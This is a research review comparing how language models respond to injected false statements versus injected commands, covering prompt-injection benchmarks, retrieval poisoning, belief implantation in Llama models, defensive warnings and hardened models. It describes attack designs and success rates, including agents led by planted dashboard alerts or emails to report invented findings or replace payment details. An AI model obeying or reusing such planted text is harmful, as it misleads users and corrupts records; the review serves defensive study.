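In ClashEval, the higher the probability a model gave the words of its own answer, the less often it preferred the document. Each rise of 10 percentage points in that probability went with a fall of 1 to 4.5 points in how often the model preferred the document, depending on the subject. If k is 20 and the document's claim gets all the probability that the model's answer leaves over, the formula predicts 99% acceptance when the model is 10% sure of its own answer and 69% when it is 90% sure. That is an average fall of 3.8 points for every 10, which is within the observed range. The formula also predicts that acceptance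 drops to 17% when the model is 99% sure, but the straight lines that Wu and colleagues fitted could not reveal such a steep drop.

Luo and colleagues' plausibility scores show the same pattern. When they put the false articles into realistic requests, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible ones and only about a quarter of the most plausible. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, models answered from memory rather than from the false statement 58% of the time for countries' official languages but 7% for company founders, whom the smaller models often couldn't name even without a false statement. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) compared well-known fictional entities with newly invented ones and found that familiarity was associated with more stable beliefs.

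Other results fit badly with the idea that models weigh a claim against what they already know. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, the subject's fame clearly affected whether most models accepted a false sentence once they had given their own answer, but GPT-5.5 and Claude accepted a lone false sentence about 99% of the time even for famous subjects. If GPT-5.5 had been 99.9% sure of the real answer, the sentence would have had to multiply the odds of the false answer by about 76,000 to reach 98.7% acceptance. An unsigned sentence doesn't deserve that much weight, so the model more likely took it as a premise without weighing it.

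How often a fact appears in training also doesn't reliably predict whether a model will believe a false claim that contradicts it. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models were clearly more likely to answer from memory, rather than from the context, for frequently mentioned countries, but the effect vanished in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. They suggest that models trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly, though their measure of frequency may also have matched the Qwen training data poorly.

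Changeable facts are even harder to reconcile with the formula. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) summarises experiments in which models were harder to persuade about changeable or disputed facts, and changeability predicted resistance better than popularity did. One would expect the opposite, with a model giving way more easily on who holds an office than on who wrote a novel, because its knowledge of the office-holder may be out of date. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect for facts such as who directed a film, where popularity mattered but the number of edits to the subject's entry in the Wikidata database didn't. The formula gives a reason to expect prior knowledge to matter, but it predicts poorly how a given model will respond to a given claim.

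### Using a claim without holding on to it

All these experiments measure belief by the answer a model gives straight after reading. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deep such belief goes by giving 24 false facts to the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Some were egregious, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance, and others were plausible recent events. One typical false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, when real recipes use about 350°F.

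They supplied each fact in three ways: in a system prompt, by directly editing the model's weights, and by training the model further on invented documents. For the prompts, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 versions, each as convincing as possible, and used the one that worked best. They then measured three aspects of belief.

The first was generality, or whether the model used the false fact when nobody asked about it. The researchers had the model write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A second model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. Except for the egregious ones, false facts supplied by prompt did well on these tests, and the model applied them to practical tasks and to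 questions several steps removed from the fact.

To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text that agreed with the false fact, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. The model often abandoned facts given in the prompt but mostly kept those it had learned from invented documents, again except for some of the egregious ones.

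Telling a model to distrust its training is a slightly odd test when the model got the fact from a prompt. The suspect claim is in the context, so the model can comply by ignoring it, whether or not it ever believed it. A model that learned the fact in training has no such passage to ignore. The debate is better evidence of shallow belief because the other model had to give reasons.

The third respect was internal representation. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the supplied facts. The probe classified most of the false facts supplied by prompt as true, and the real facts they contradicted as false, so by this measure the model did believe its prompt.

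Slocum and colleagues then ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They supplied 20 false and 20 true facts, added 20 true facts they had not supplied, and trained probes to tell true from false. Each probe was trained on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested on the one left out. The probes could distinguish the false facts supplied by prompt from true statements. The researchers take this result and the collapse under pressure to indicate that the model "knows" the statements are false, but they caution that the probes might be detecting some other peculiarity of the supplied text rather than disbelief.

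So a model can use a claim from the context in its work without treating it as settled knowledge. The claim can still do harm in a case like the supplier's email, because the agent only has to accept the fraudulent account number until it fills in the payment form, and agents don't usually debate a claim before acting on it. The experiment may overstate the danger from a planted sentence, though, since it used a long, carefully chosen system prompt, which carries a developer's authority that a line in an email lacks.

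### Whether claims set off a truth check

Injected claims may fail where injected instructions succeed because a model checks claims against what it learned in training. "The capital of France is London" contradicts that knowledge, while an instruction such as "List every file in this folder" does not.

Some models check claims even when they shouldn't. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) asked ten open models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. Across 1,000 statements, the models answered correctly 28 percentage points more often when X was true than when it was false.

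The gap in accuracy between true and false statements depended on the verb. With "I vaguely remember", the models did 50 points better on true statements, but with "I seriously doubt", they did 14 points better on false ones. In 43% of a sample of written reasoning, the models mainly checked whether the statement was true. When it was false, they reached the right answer in 25% of those cases, compared with 76% of the rest.

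Nguyen and Salim then varied the instructions, which gives better evidence of cause. For four verbs, including "believe" and "think", accuracy on false statements was 48% without extra instructions. It fell to 37% when the prompt required fact-checking and rose to 81% when the prompt forbade fact-checking. The models could tell what the user believed but tended to judge whether the user was right instead.

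Models don't always fact-check the false statements they read. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models to turn short database entries about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some entries were true, some were altered, and some described invented entities. Sentences based on altered entries scored only 0.05 points lower than those based on true ones on a five-point scale of faithfulness to the entry. Telling the models to treat the entries as authoritative changed almost nothing.

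There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Scout, which was given 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote the correct year, 1620. But many of the facts were obscure, and even the best model sorted entries into true, altered and invented with only 54% accuracy, so the models often had little knowledge that the entries could contradict. The larger models, however, were nearly as faithful to entries they had classified as altered as to those they had classified as true, so they apparently repeated entries even when they doubted them.

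Together, these studies suggest that whether a model checks a claim depends more on the task than on the claim. "Do I believe that X?" looks a lot like a question about whether X is true, and models answer it as one. A request to put data into words doesn't ask whether the data are true. A document followed by a question about its subject is somewhere in between, which may be why results from that design vary so much with the prompt.

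Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Too Big to Fool*, come closest to testing claims and instructions side by side. They gave a smaller and a larger model from each of four families the same multiple-choice questions, adding either a hint that named a wrong option as correct or an instruction to choose a wrong option. In every family, the larger model lost proportionally less accuracy to the false hint than the smaller one did. In every family except Gemma, the larger model lost more accuracy under the instruction, which means it obeyed better.

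Larger models know more, so opposite effects of size are expected if claims compete with knowledge and instructions don't. But the hint and the instruction weren't matched, because the hint named a particular wrong answer while the instruction allowed any wrong answer. Deliberately choosing a wrong answer also requires knowing the right one, so greater knowledge would help larger models obey this instruction even if it didn't affect whether they obey instructions in general. Both texts also came with the question itself, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when they come from a web page.

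This explanation also needs a qualification, because although models don't check instructions for truth, many have learned to check who is giving them. GPT-5.4, for example, openly rejected some of the commands that Guo and colleagues planted. A model could have strong defences against commands and against claims it can recognise as false, but neither defence would apply to a plausible false statement about an unfamiliar subject. The model could catch such a statement only by checking its source.

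### Facts a model could not have known

The knowledge-conflict design begins by removing every question that the model can't answer unaided. The remaining questions cover well-known facts and, at best, specialist ones, where models have the most knowledge that could contradict a false claim. The results therefore tend to make models look more sceptical than they would be about a customer's order number, a colleague's new role or yesterday's price.

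GPT-4o answered 9% of Wu and colleagues' news questions correctly from memory and 97% when given the right article. Relying on the article is desirable here. But a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for telling a true figure from a slightly altered one, so GPT-4o would presumably have repeated many altered figures too.

None of these experiments tests private records such as order numbers. Such a test could not use the usual opening step or the context-following rate. It could plant one of two equally plausible numbers at random and record, over all trials, how often the model repeats that number or enters it in a form. Changing only who appears to have supplied the number would show whether the model's response depends on the source or the model simply copies the only number it has.

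## Experiments that put the same content as a command and as a statement

Experiments that compare commands with statements have produced mixed results on which works better. Models do seem to differ in which one affects them more, but the experiments also differ from one another, and most changed something besides the wording.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the accounts clerk asks an agent to put the supplier's next delivery in the calendar. The order system gives the date as Thursday, and an experimenter wants to know how often an email gets the agent to enter Tuesday instead. One version of the email tells the agent to enter Tuesday, another states that the delivery is on Tuesday, and a third mentions Tuesday only as the day the supplier's office is closed. The sender, the length of the email and the clerk's request stay the same, and the experimenter counts the trials in which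 the agent enters Tuesday.

The third version measures how often agents would have entered Tuesday anyway, perhaps by copying a day they had just read. Let c be the share of trials in which the agent enters Tuesday after the command, s the share after the statement and n the share after the third version. The command's effect is c − n and the statement's is s − n. The difference between these effects is c − s, so the experimenter can rank them without the third version. But if s is 30%, the experimenter needs n to tell whether the statement had any effect.

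In the first two studies in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 was asked for the code assigned to an item and could answer with one of three code words or abstain. The right code never appeared in the conversation. A false one appeared in a tool output or an earlier assistant message, and the first study included a control in which neither mentioned the item. A model that picked a code word at random would choose the false one a third of the time, which could be mistaken for belief without a control. The studies varied where the false code appeared, not whether the text gave a command, but they would be a good basis for a matched comparison of commands and statements on a recent model.

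The command and the statement also need the same target. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about false answers, since a model may adopt one wrong answer more easily than another.

A further difficulty is that an ordinary command differs from an ordinary statement in two ways, its grammar and what it calls for. A full experiment would vary them separately:

| | Worded as a command | Worded as a statement |
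|---|---|---|
| Calls for an action | "Enter Tuesday as the delivery date." | "The delivery date is to be entered as Tuesday." |
| Calls only for belief | "Remember that the delivery is on Tuesday." | "The delivery is on Tuesday." |

"Enter Tuesday" and "The delivery is on Tuesday" differ both in grammatical form and in whether they give the model something to do. If the first works better, we can't tell which difference was responsible. Testing the other two sentences would settle that. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its classification of prompt injections, separating an instruction reworded as a statement from a false account of the situation.

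Rewording a command as a statement doesn't necessarily remove the instruction, which matters for experiments that compare the two. Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, took the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and translated it into Mandarin, French and Spanish. One passage said which tools to avoid when saving a set of code changes. Mason replaced its commands with a list of what was disabled and what was required, then tested four models. After the change, how well the models followed the passage varied 81% less between languages, mostly because Claude Haiku 4.5's score with the Mandarin prompt rose from 0 to 1. Haiku followed the list at least as well as it had followed the commands, though each test had only three trials and a developer's system prompt is not injected text.

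None of the experiments below tests all four kinds of sentence.

### Nineteen ways to word a falsehood

In July 2026, Du and colleagues published EoBench, a benchmark that keeps content and channel fixed more strictly than the other studies. They took 3,462 facts from a public set of questions and replaced each correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as London for the capital of France. They then used templates to word each falsehood in 19 ways, which produced 65,778 versions. Each version came directly before the question, as if the user had written both.

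For each model, Du and colleagues kept only the facts that it got right without the added sentence. Two of the 18 models got too few facts right to be useful, which left 16. They ranked the 19 wordings by context-following rate in each model, averaged the ranks across models, and checked whether each average differed from what random shuffling would produce.

Six wordings ranked significantly higher than chance: the tone people use with small children, imperatives such as "Remember that ...", formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals. Counterfactuals, questions, hedged statements ("might be") and reports of what someone else believes ranked significantly lower.

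The plain statement is on neither list. Imperatives therefore did better than the typical wording in a set that includes sarcasm, hearsay and hedging, but the test doesn't show that they did better than stating the falsehood plainly. Ranks also don't show the size of an advantage, because a wording that came first in every model by one percentage point would rank as high as one that came first by fifty.

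It is also unclear how much the imperative mood contributes to the result. Two of the other persuasive types often use it, as in "Suppose London is the capital of France" and "Just accept" that it is. But a supposition invites the model to answer as if the claim were true, and formal language and appeals to authority need no imperative. Most of the persuasive wordings sound committed, or at least not doubtful, while three of the four weak ones distance the speaker from the claim. The fourth, the question, asks for agreement without asserting anything outright.

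For injected text, the bigger limitation is that EoBench's imperatives call only for belief, not action. They also appear in the user's message, and a user can legitimately ask a model to remember something. The author of a web page has no authority to make that request.

The models had at most 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models followed the context less often. However, the effect of wording grew with size in the Gemma models and some of the others, so wording might matter more in large models even if they accept fewer falsehoods overall. Instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests, mostly followed the context less often than their base versions, but the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B followed it 18.1 percentage points more often.

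### Three alerts on a dashboard

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured an agent's actions in 120 test cases built around simulated jobs in software, finance, healthcare, law and computer operations. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can read files, write emails and run programs. In each case, the researchers planted text in a skill file, an email from an apparently trusted colleague or a web page. The agent came across this text late in a 64-turn conversation, after more than 40 turns of ordinary work. An attack counted as successful only if the agent fully carried out the harmful action, and the majority outcome of three runs decided each case.

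The table gives attack success rates on OpenClaw, in percent. The averages cover only these five models. Wei and colleagues' published averages (69.4%, 60.5% and 38.4%) also include runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two other agent programs, so they count the most resistant model three times.

| Model | Skill file | Email | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
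| Kimi K2.5 | 77.5 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 60.0 |
| Average | 75.5 | 60.5 | 43.0 |

Attacks through skill files, which consist of instructions, succeeded most often with every model on OpenClaw. That doesn't show that instructions are more effective than claims, because agents are also supposed to trust skill files more than web pages. The order also changed on another agent program, Nanobot, where attacks on Sonnet succeeded in 62.5% of cases through emails and 50% through skill files.

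The evidence on wording comes from three web-page cases in the computer operations job. In each, Sonnet read a compliance dashboard with an official-looking alert. The first alert told it to update the deployment history in a database. Sonnet checked four other sources, which didn't support the alert, and didn't change the database. The second told it to use a particular identifier in the incident log. Sonnet refused, gave five reasons, and called the text a prompt injection. But it quoted the identifier in its warning, which Wei and colleagues counted as a partial success for the attacker. The third alert gave no order and only stated that a fingerprint of the company's infrastructure didn't match the live system. Sonnet believed this and reported the invented fingerprint to a vice-president as a serious problem.

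Three cases with one model can't support Wei and colleagues' broad conclusion that commands set off Sonnet's defences, whatever the quality of the page, and that statements get past all of them. The cases also differ in more than wording. The first two alerts called for changes to a record, while the third needed only to appear in a report, and reporting discrepancies is part of an agent's job during an incident. In a matched experiment, all three alerts would have targeted the same entry in the same document.

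Some of the claims may also have been easier to check than others. In the first case, both the database and a status panel on the same page contradicted the alert. If there was no such evidence against the third alert, Sonnet may have accepted it because it was harder to refute.

Wei and colleagues' account of how they built the benchmark fits this explanation better than their rule. Their first 12 designs for web attacks were dashboards that showed false values without telling the agent what to do with them. All 12 failed with every model they tried, because the agents found different values in local files and trusted those. An email giving a false value also failed when the company's files contradicted it. In the finance job, a false sanctions alert led Gemini 2.5 Pro to replace correct payment details, but Sonnet resisted it however severe the alert was. So Sonnet does check some statements,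 and the three cases show at most that it didn't check a statement that looked like a finding to pass on.

### Falsified industrial documents

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, a Purdue University study with many more trials, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models produce structured documents from source material, for example by turning inspectors' notes into a quality report or extracting prices from suppliers' offers. They planted text in the source document or at the end of the prompt. The text was meant to make the model do one of five things: override the original instructions, leave out information, falsify information, break the required format, or leak something confidential.

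Across 3,000 trials with five kinds of injected text, 65.1% of the attacks succeeded. Overrides succeeded least often, at 47.7%. Falsification succeeded most often in all six tasks, with rates from 74% for procurement to 97% for maintenance orders. GPT-4o followed 30% of overrides but produced the false information every time. Against the Claude model, overrides never worked, falsification worked 45% of the time, and the other three kinds worked between 1% and 5% of the time.

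The falsification texts were also instructions, so this pattern does not establish that models have learned to refuse commands but not to doubt claims. Watson and colleagues define falsification as replacing true information with false information, and they say it succeeds because the model "is simply told" that something is wrong and needs altering. When Claude resisted one attempt to change a price, it described the text as an embedded instruction. The study therefore compares an instruction to abandon part of the task with an instruction to correct a detail. The second fits the user's request much better, so the gap may be due more to plausibility than to the difference between commands and statements.

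The scoring method could also have inflated Claude's 45%. Watson and colleagues detected successful attacks by searching the outputs for known signs of each one. When Claude warned about the altered price, it repeated the false price and gave the correct one as the real quotation. If the search looked for the false price anywhere in the output, it would have counted this refusal as a success. Something similar did happen with a confidential reference number, which Claude repeated while flagging it as suspicious.

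Other details make the rates harder to interpret. The list of models names Claude 4.6 Sonnet, but the results refer to Claude Sonnet 5, so it isn't clear which model had the 45% rate. The description of the experiment gives three variants of each kind of text, which would make 4,500 trials across six tasks, five documents per task, five models and two ways of planting the text. The figure of 3,000 trials corresponds to two variants. If the trials were evenly divided, each model's rate for each kind of text is based on 120 trials, which is enough to distinguish 0% from 45% but not to explain the difference.

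Placement affected the results for every kind of text. Overrides succeeded in 58% of trials when placed at the end of the prompt and 37% when placed in the source document. A model may reasonably give more weight to text in the prompt, since that is where the user's instructions are.

### One bad document among several

Other researchers have planted text in the collections that question-answering systems search. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds a few documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's context. An attacker who can add a document to the collection may be able to change the answer. This setting suits a matched comparison because researchers can plant either a command or a false passage to try to produce the same wrong answer through the same channel.

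Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, planted one document per question and tested older GPT models. On questions from Natural Questions, a command to give the wrong answer succeeded 67% to 85% of the time. A passage that only supported the wrong answer succeeded 52% to 69% of the time, but one that also called the right answer outdated succeeded 89% to 97% of the time.

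The command worked better than the plain passage but worse than the passage that gave the model a reason to disbelieve the genuine documents. This is probably because the genuine documents gave the right answer, and the plain passage did nothing to counter them, whereas the command told the model to disregard them. If that explains the order, planted text worked better when it countered the competing evidence, and a statement could do that as well as a command could.

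*CPA-RAG* (2025) gives confidence intervals for a similar comparison, also on Natural Questions. Commands succeeded 80% of the time (95% confidence interval 71% to 87%), passages of disinformation 67% (57% to 75%) and another type of false passage 83% (75% to 89%). The two types of false passage differed from each other by more than either differed from commands, so commands could appear more or less effective than statements depending on which type an experiment used.

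Statements alone can also be very effective against small models. Lu and colleagues tested no commands, but their false documents succeeded in 61% to 91% of cases with four open models of four to eight billion parameters. The tests used reduced collections, one with 115 to 127 genuine passages for 100 questions, so the rates might be lower in a full-sized collection. Even so, small models with little or no hardening clearly do not ignore claims.

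### A warning that stops commands but not false rules

*Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) provides the best evidence on hardening. Models had to classify comments as toxic or harmless, reviews as positive or negative, and emails as spam or legitimate. Liu and colleagues added injected text to the end of each item. Some injections were commands that conflicted with the user's task. Others gave false rules for sorting, such as a wrong test for spam, without telling the model which label to choose. For both types, they counted the items that the model classified correctly without the injection but incorrectly with it.

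They also repeated the attacks with a defensive instruction added to the trusted prompt. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Gemma 3 27B with and without this instruction.

| Injected text | Comments | With warning | Reviews | With warning | Spam | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short command (18 tokens) | 98.7 | 4.7 | 94.9 | 1.8 | 100.0 | 21.8 |
| Long command attack (401 tokens) | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 45.6 | 93.5 | 73.1 |
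| False rules only (55 tokens) | 54.8 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 55.3 | 45.5 | 33.7 |
| False rules with reasoning (200 tokens) | 93.7 | 94.2 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 96.1 | 96.1 |

Without the warning, the short command was more effective than the false rules alone by 37 to 55 percentage points, but adding the warning made the rules more effective on all three tasks. The model, the channel and the outcome stayed the same, so none of them explains the reversal. The warning nearly eliminated the short command's effect on comments and reviews but left the rules about as effective as before.

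The reversal depends on the command and the model, though. The warning barely reduced the long command attack's success on comments, and on spam that attack succeeded more often than the short set of rules. On Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the short command succeeded less often than the false rules even without a warning (20.5% against 61.6% on comments), but the long command attack succeeded every time.

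False rules are also procedural content, like the supplier's policy on payments, rather than simple claims. The version with reasoning showed how the rules led to the wrong label, so it gave the model an argument as well as a rule. For Gemma without the warning, removing the reasoning reduced the effect by 36 to 51 percentage points.

The commands also disrupted the user's task more than the false rules did. When Liu and colleagues added harmless requests to the trusted prompt, such as a request for a certain output format, Gemma followed them about as often with the false rules present as without any attack. With the commands present, it followed each request less than half the time. The false rules were thus task-preserving in Chang and colleagues' sense, while the commands tended to displace the task. A warning might work against commands because they displace the task, rather than because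 they are imperatives. Testing this would require a command that fits the task, such as an instruction to apply the same false rule.

Liu and colleagues also tested models hardened by two methods. StruQ trains a model to take instructions only from a separately marked part of its input. SecAlign trains it to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions. Against the StruQ model, false rules with reasoning succeeded 47% to 59% of the time, and the best command attack on each task succeeded 11% to 40% of the time. Against the SecAlign model, the rules succeeded more often than the best command attack on reviews (22.8% vs. 3.7%), about as often on comments (15.2% vs. 15.4%), and less often on spam (55.3% vs. 84.8%).

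### Whether hardening reverses the gap

Together, these experiments suggest that commands work better than statements against weakly hardened models, and worse against strongly hardened ones. Part of this is almost true by definition. If we call a model strongly hardened because it rarely obeys planted commands, then c, the success rate of commands, is close to zero, and any false statement that works occasionally will do better. Whether hardening also protects against false statements depends on whether it lowers s, their success rate. If s stays the same, hardening protects only against commands. If s falls too, hardening gives some protection against false statements, but less than against commands.

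Gemma's results with the warning are the clearest case of s staying the same, since false rules with reasoning worked equally well with and without the warning. The StruQ and SecAlign models were instead trained to resist injected instructions, and false rules worked less well on them than on Gemma. The training may have helped against false rules too, or the underlying models may have been harder to fool to begin with. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it doesn't include the models before hardening.

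In the Purdue study, the Claude model was less likely than GPT-4o to obey overrides and much less likely to produce false information. In Wu and colleagues' ClashEval experiments, an older Claude model adopted errors from documents about half as often as GPT-4o. Claude models may therefore be more resistant to both kinds of text, but comparisons between companies' models can't show whether that is due to hardening, greater general ability or something else in their training.

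The other half of the idea, that commands win against weakly hardened models, has less support. It is true of the short command and the short rules on Gemma, and of commands and plain false passages on the old GPT models. It is false for the short command on Qwen3-4B and for passages that called the right answer outdated. The Purdue study also goes against it, though the study's categories are of uncertain value. Overrides succeeded 47.7% of the time overall, which, with equal numbers of trials per model, implies an average of about 70% against the three open models, while falsification nearly always succeeded against most models. EoBench can't test the idea, because it has no commands to take an action and doesn't compare imperatives directly with plain statements.

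Some results from newer models point in the opposite direction. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that explicit requests to save something to an agent's memory worked far better than notes or indirect phrasing on GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) found that a model that refuses a bare command may obey it when it is worded as a conditional.

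We have the least evidence about the strongest models. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 almost never followed commands in a fixed wording, but they didn't test claims. The experiments with false codes tested claims on Opus 5 but not commands. The tasks, channels and outcomes also differed, so the two results can't be combined. We can say with some confidence only that defences that stop simple commands can fail to stop false rules, as happened in Gemma, and that no experiment has shown how large that difference is for a plain false claim in a current model.

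The main comparisons differ in the following ways:

| Study | Models | Channel | What did better | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 16 open models, up to 30 billion parameters | User message | Imperatives ranked above chance, plain statements on neither list | The imperatives call for belief, not action |
| Wei and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Web page | Statement | Three cases with different outcomes |
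| Watson and colleagues | GPT-4o, one Claude model, three small open models | Source document or prompt | Falsification over overrides | The falsification texts also instruct |
| Zhang and colleagues | Older GPT models | Retrieved document | Command over a plain false passage, but not over one calling the right answer outdated | The texts deal differently with competing documents |
| Liu and colleagues, no defence | Gemma 3 27B | Item to be sorted | Short command over short rules | Rules are procedural content, not plain claims |
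| Liu and colleagues, with warning | Gemma 3 27B | Item to be sorted | Short rules over short command | A long command attack still often worked |
| Liu and colleagues, hardened | StruQ and SecAlign models | Item to be sorted | Rules in four of six comparisons with the best command | No results for the same models before hardening |

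## What training and in-context learning contribute

If injected commands influence models more than injected claims do, one explanation is that developers train models to carry out requests but don't train them to believe what they read. To make an assistant, developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They then train it on requests paired with good replies, which is called instruction tuning. Preference training often follows, in which the model learns to favour the better of two replies.

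The explanation has three premises. Instruction tuning rewards a model for carrying out requests. It gives no comparable reward for adopting assertions. And the habit of obeying spreads from the user's requests to commands that someone else has planted in the context. If all three hold, tuning should raise the success rate of commands by more than it raises that of claims:

(c after tuning − c before) > (s after tuning − s before)

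If tuning raised the success rate of commands (c) from 5% to 60% and that of matching statements (s) from 40% to 45%, the explanation would have passed its test.

The explanation does not predict which rate is higher in the base model, and it could well be the rate for claims. A base model given an email that says "Enter Tuesday as the delivery date" might continue the email with another instruction or with the sender's signature. But a statement that the delivery is on Tuesday makes "Tuesday" more likely in almost any continuation that mentions the date.

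No experiment has measured all four rates in the same model. Researchers have tested parts of the explanation separately, and their results support the second premise least.

### How little training obedience needs

Tuning can make models better at responding to requests even when the training data contains no requests. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted the requests from 1,030 request-reply pairs and trained two base models on the replies alone. Another language model then compared their answers to new requests with those of normally tuned versions. For Llama-2-7B, the model trained only on replies won 43.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality, while the untuned base model won 2.4%.

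The link between a request and a suitable reply must therefore come mostly from the base model. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by measuring how often a model gives a higher probability to the right reply than to a good reply to some other request. The rate was 80.4% for the base Llama and 77.4% for the tuned model. The base model could already match replies to requests, but it gave too little probability to replying at all.

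Training on some narrow tasks also worked to some extent. A Llama trained only to write poems from titles won 22.9% of comparisons on general requests, and one trained only on school maths problems won 23.7%. Training on chess moves didn't help (2.1%). Hewitt and colleagues also got a win rate of 24.4% by combining the base model with three handwritten rules, which gradually raised the chance of ending the reply, penalised repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words.

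These are old, small models, and Llama-2's pretraining data may have included examples of instructions. OLMo's developers didn't deliberately add any to its data, and that model gave similar results. The requests also came from the user, so the experiments don't show whether the models would follow a command on a web page. But if training on poems makes a model write recipes on request, it isn't surprising that training on users' requests makes models obey other people's requests too, which supports the third premise.

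Training does reward adopting assertions, at least when they come in a document the user wants the model to use, so the second premise looks wrong as stated. Text prediction rewards a model for taking assertions as given, because a document that gives Tuesday as the delivery day in its first line usually continues as if that were true. Developers also train assistants to answer questions from supplied passages and to report what tools return, and these tasks reward a model for repeating what it has read.

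### What tuning does to the acceptance of false claims

Two studies found that tuning changes how readily models accept false claims, but one found an increase and the other a decrease. If tuning rewarded only obedience, it should have little effect on whether models accept such claims.

*Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang and colleagues, 2025) compared four open models with their base versions on multiple-choice questions, each accompanied by a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer. For a question whose correct answer was Delaware, the paragraph argued that Virginia was the first US state because English colonists founded Jamestown there in 1607. The study counted how often a model switched to the paragraph's answer on questions it had answered correctly without the paragraph. Unlike the context-following rate, this measure keeps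 all of those questions in the denominator.

They also varied who appeared to supply the paragraph by putting it in a separate message labelled as the user's or the assistant's own. The table gives the percentage of known questions on which each model switched, averaged over the three question sets.

| Model | From the user: base | From the user: tuned | From the assistant: base | From the assistant: tuned |
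|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.1 | 70.6 | 63.2 | 46.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3 | 80.9 | 62.0 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.5 | 70.7 | 65.7 | 73.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.9 | 77.1 | 61.8 | 74.4 |

Tuning made every model switch more often after paragraphs from the user. Han and colleagues repeated the test with paragraphs that appealed to credibility or emotion, and the tuned version switched more often in all 36 comparisons across model, question set and style. They say that susceptibility shifted from the assistant's role to the user's. The ranking of the two roles did shift that way in three of the four models, but only Llama 3 8B became less susceptible to paragraphs from the assistant. The other three became more susceptible to paragraphs from both roles, with a larger increase for the user's.

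Du and colleagues found nearly the reverse with EoBench's one-sentence falsehoods, where base models mostly followed the context at least as much as their tuned versions did.

Neither the choice of models nor the placement of the falsehood can explain why the two studies disagree. Both tested Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning raised its rate of following false context by 31 percentage points in Han and colleagues' experiment, but in Du and colleagues' it was among the models whose tuned version followed false context much less than the base version did. Du and colleagues put the falsehood directly before the question. Han and colleagues had a similar version with everything in one user message, and tuning still raised Llama 3.1's rate there from 43% to 75%.

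A more likely cause is Han and colleagues' system prompt, which told the models to choose the correct answer "based on the document". Tuned models follow instructions better, and here that meant choosing the document's answer. When Han and colleagues added that the model should use its own knowledge if the document seemed wrong, GPT-4o's average rate on one set of questions fell by 69% relative to its earlier level, and GPT-4o mini's fell by 20%. Much of GPT-4o's apparent gullibility was therefore compliance. However, the four open models hardly changed. They may have missed the errors or followed the added instruction poorly, so the explanation is less certain for the models that have base versions to compare.

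Careless answering alone could also make the two measures conflict. Suppose a tuned model switches on 80% of known questions with four options, and its base version has the same leanings but answers at random half the time. The base version's rate would be about 53%, halfway between 80% and 25%. Now suppose another tuned model has a context-following rate of 20% on Du and colleagues' paired yes-or-no questions. If its base version also answers half the pairs at random, the contradictory pairs drop out and the rate rises to 30%. Tuning would seem to increase susceptibility in one study and reduce it in the other, though it had changed only how reliably the model answers. Some extra randomness is likely in base models, because they have no chat format of their own and Han and colleagues had to make one up for them.

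Finally, a paragraph of argument may affect tuned models differently from a bare sentence. Changing one of these factors at a time would show which ones matter. The simplest such experiment would be to rerun Han and colleagues' test without the words about the document.

### Confidence in the truth, or resistance to pressure

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, with results closer to those of Du and colleagues. They tested 56 open models, including 23 pairs of base and tuned versions, on questions with one true and one false option. The prompt added a reason to choose the false option, such as the user's opinion, an expert's endorsement or a bribe, but didn't ask the model to rely on the added text.

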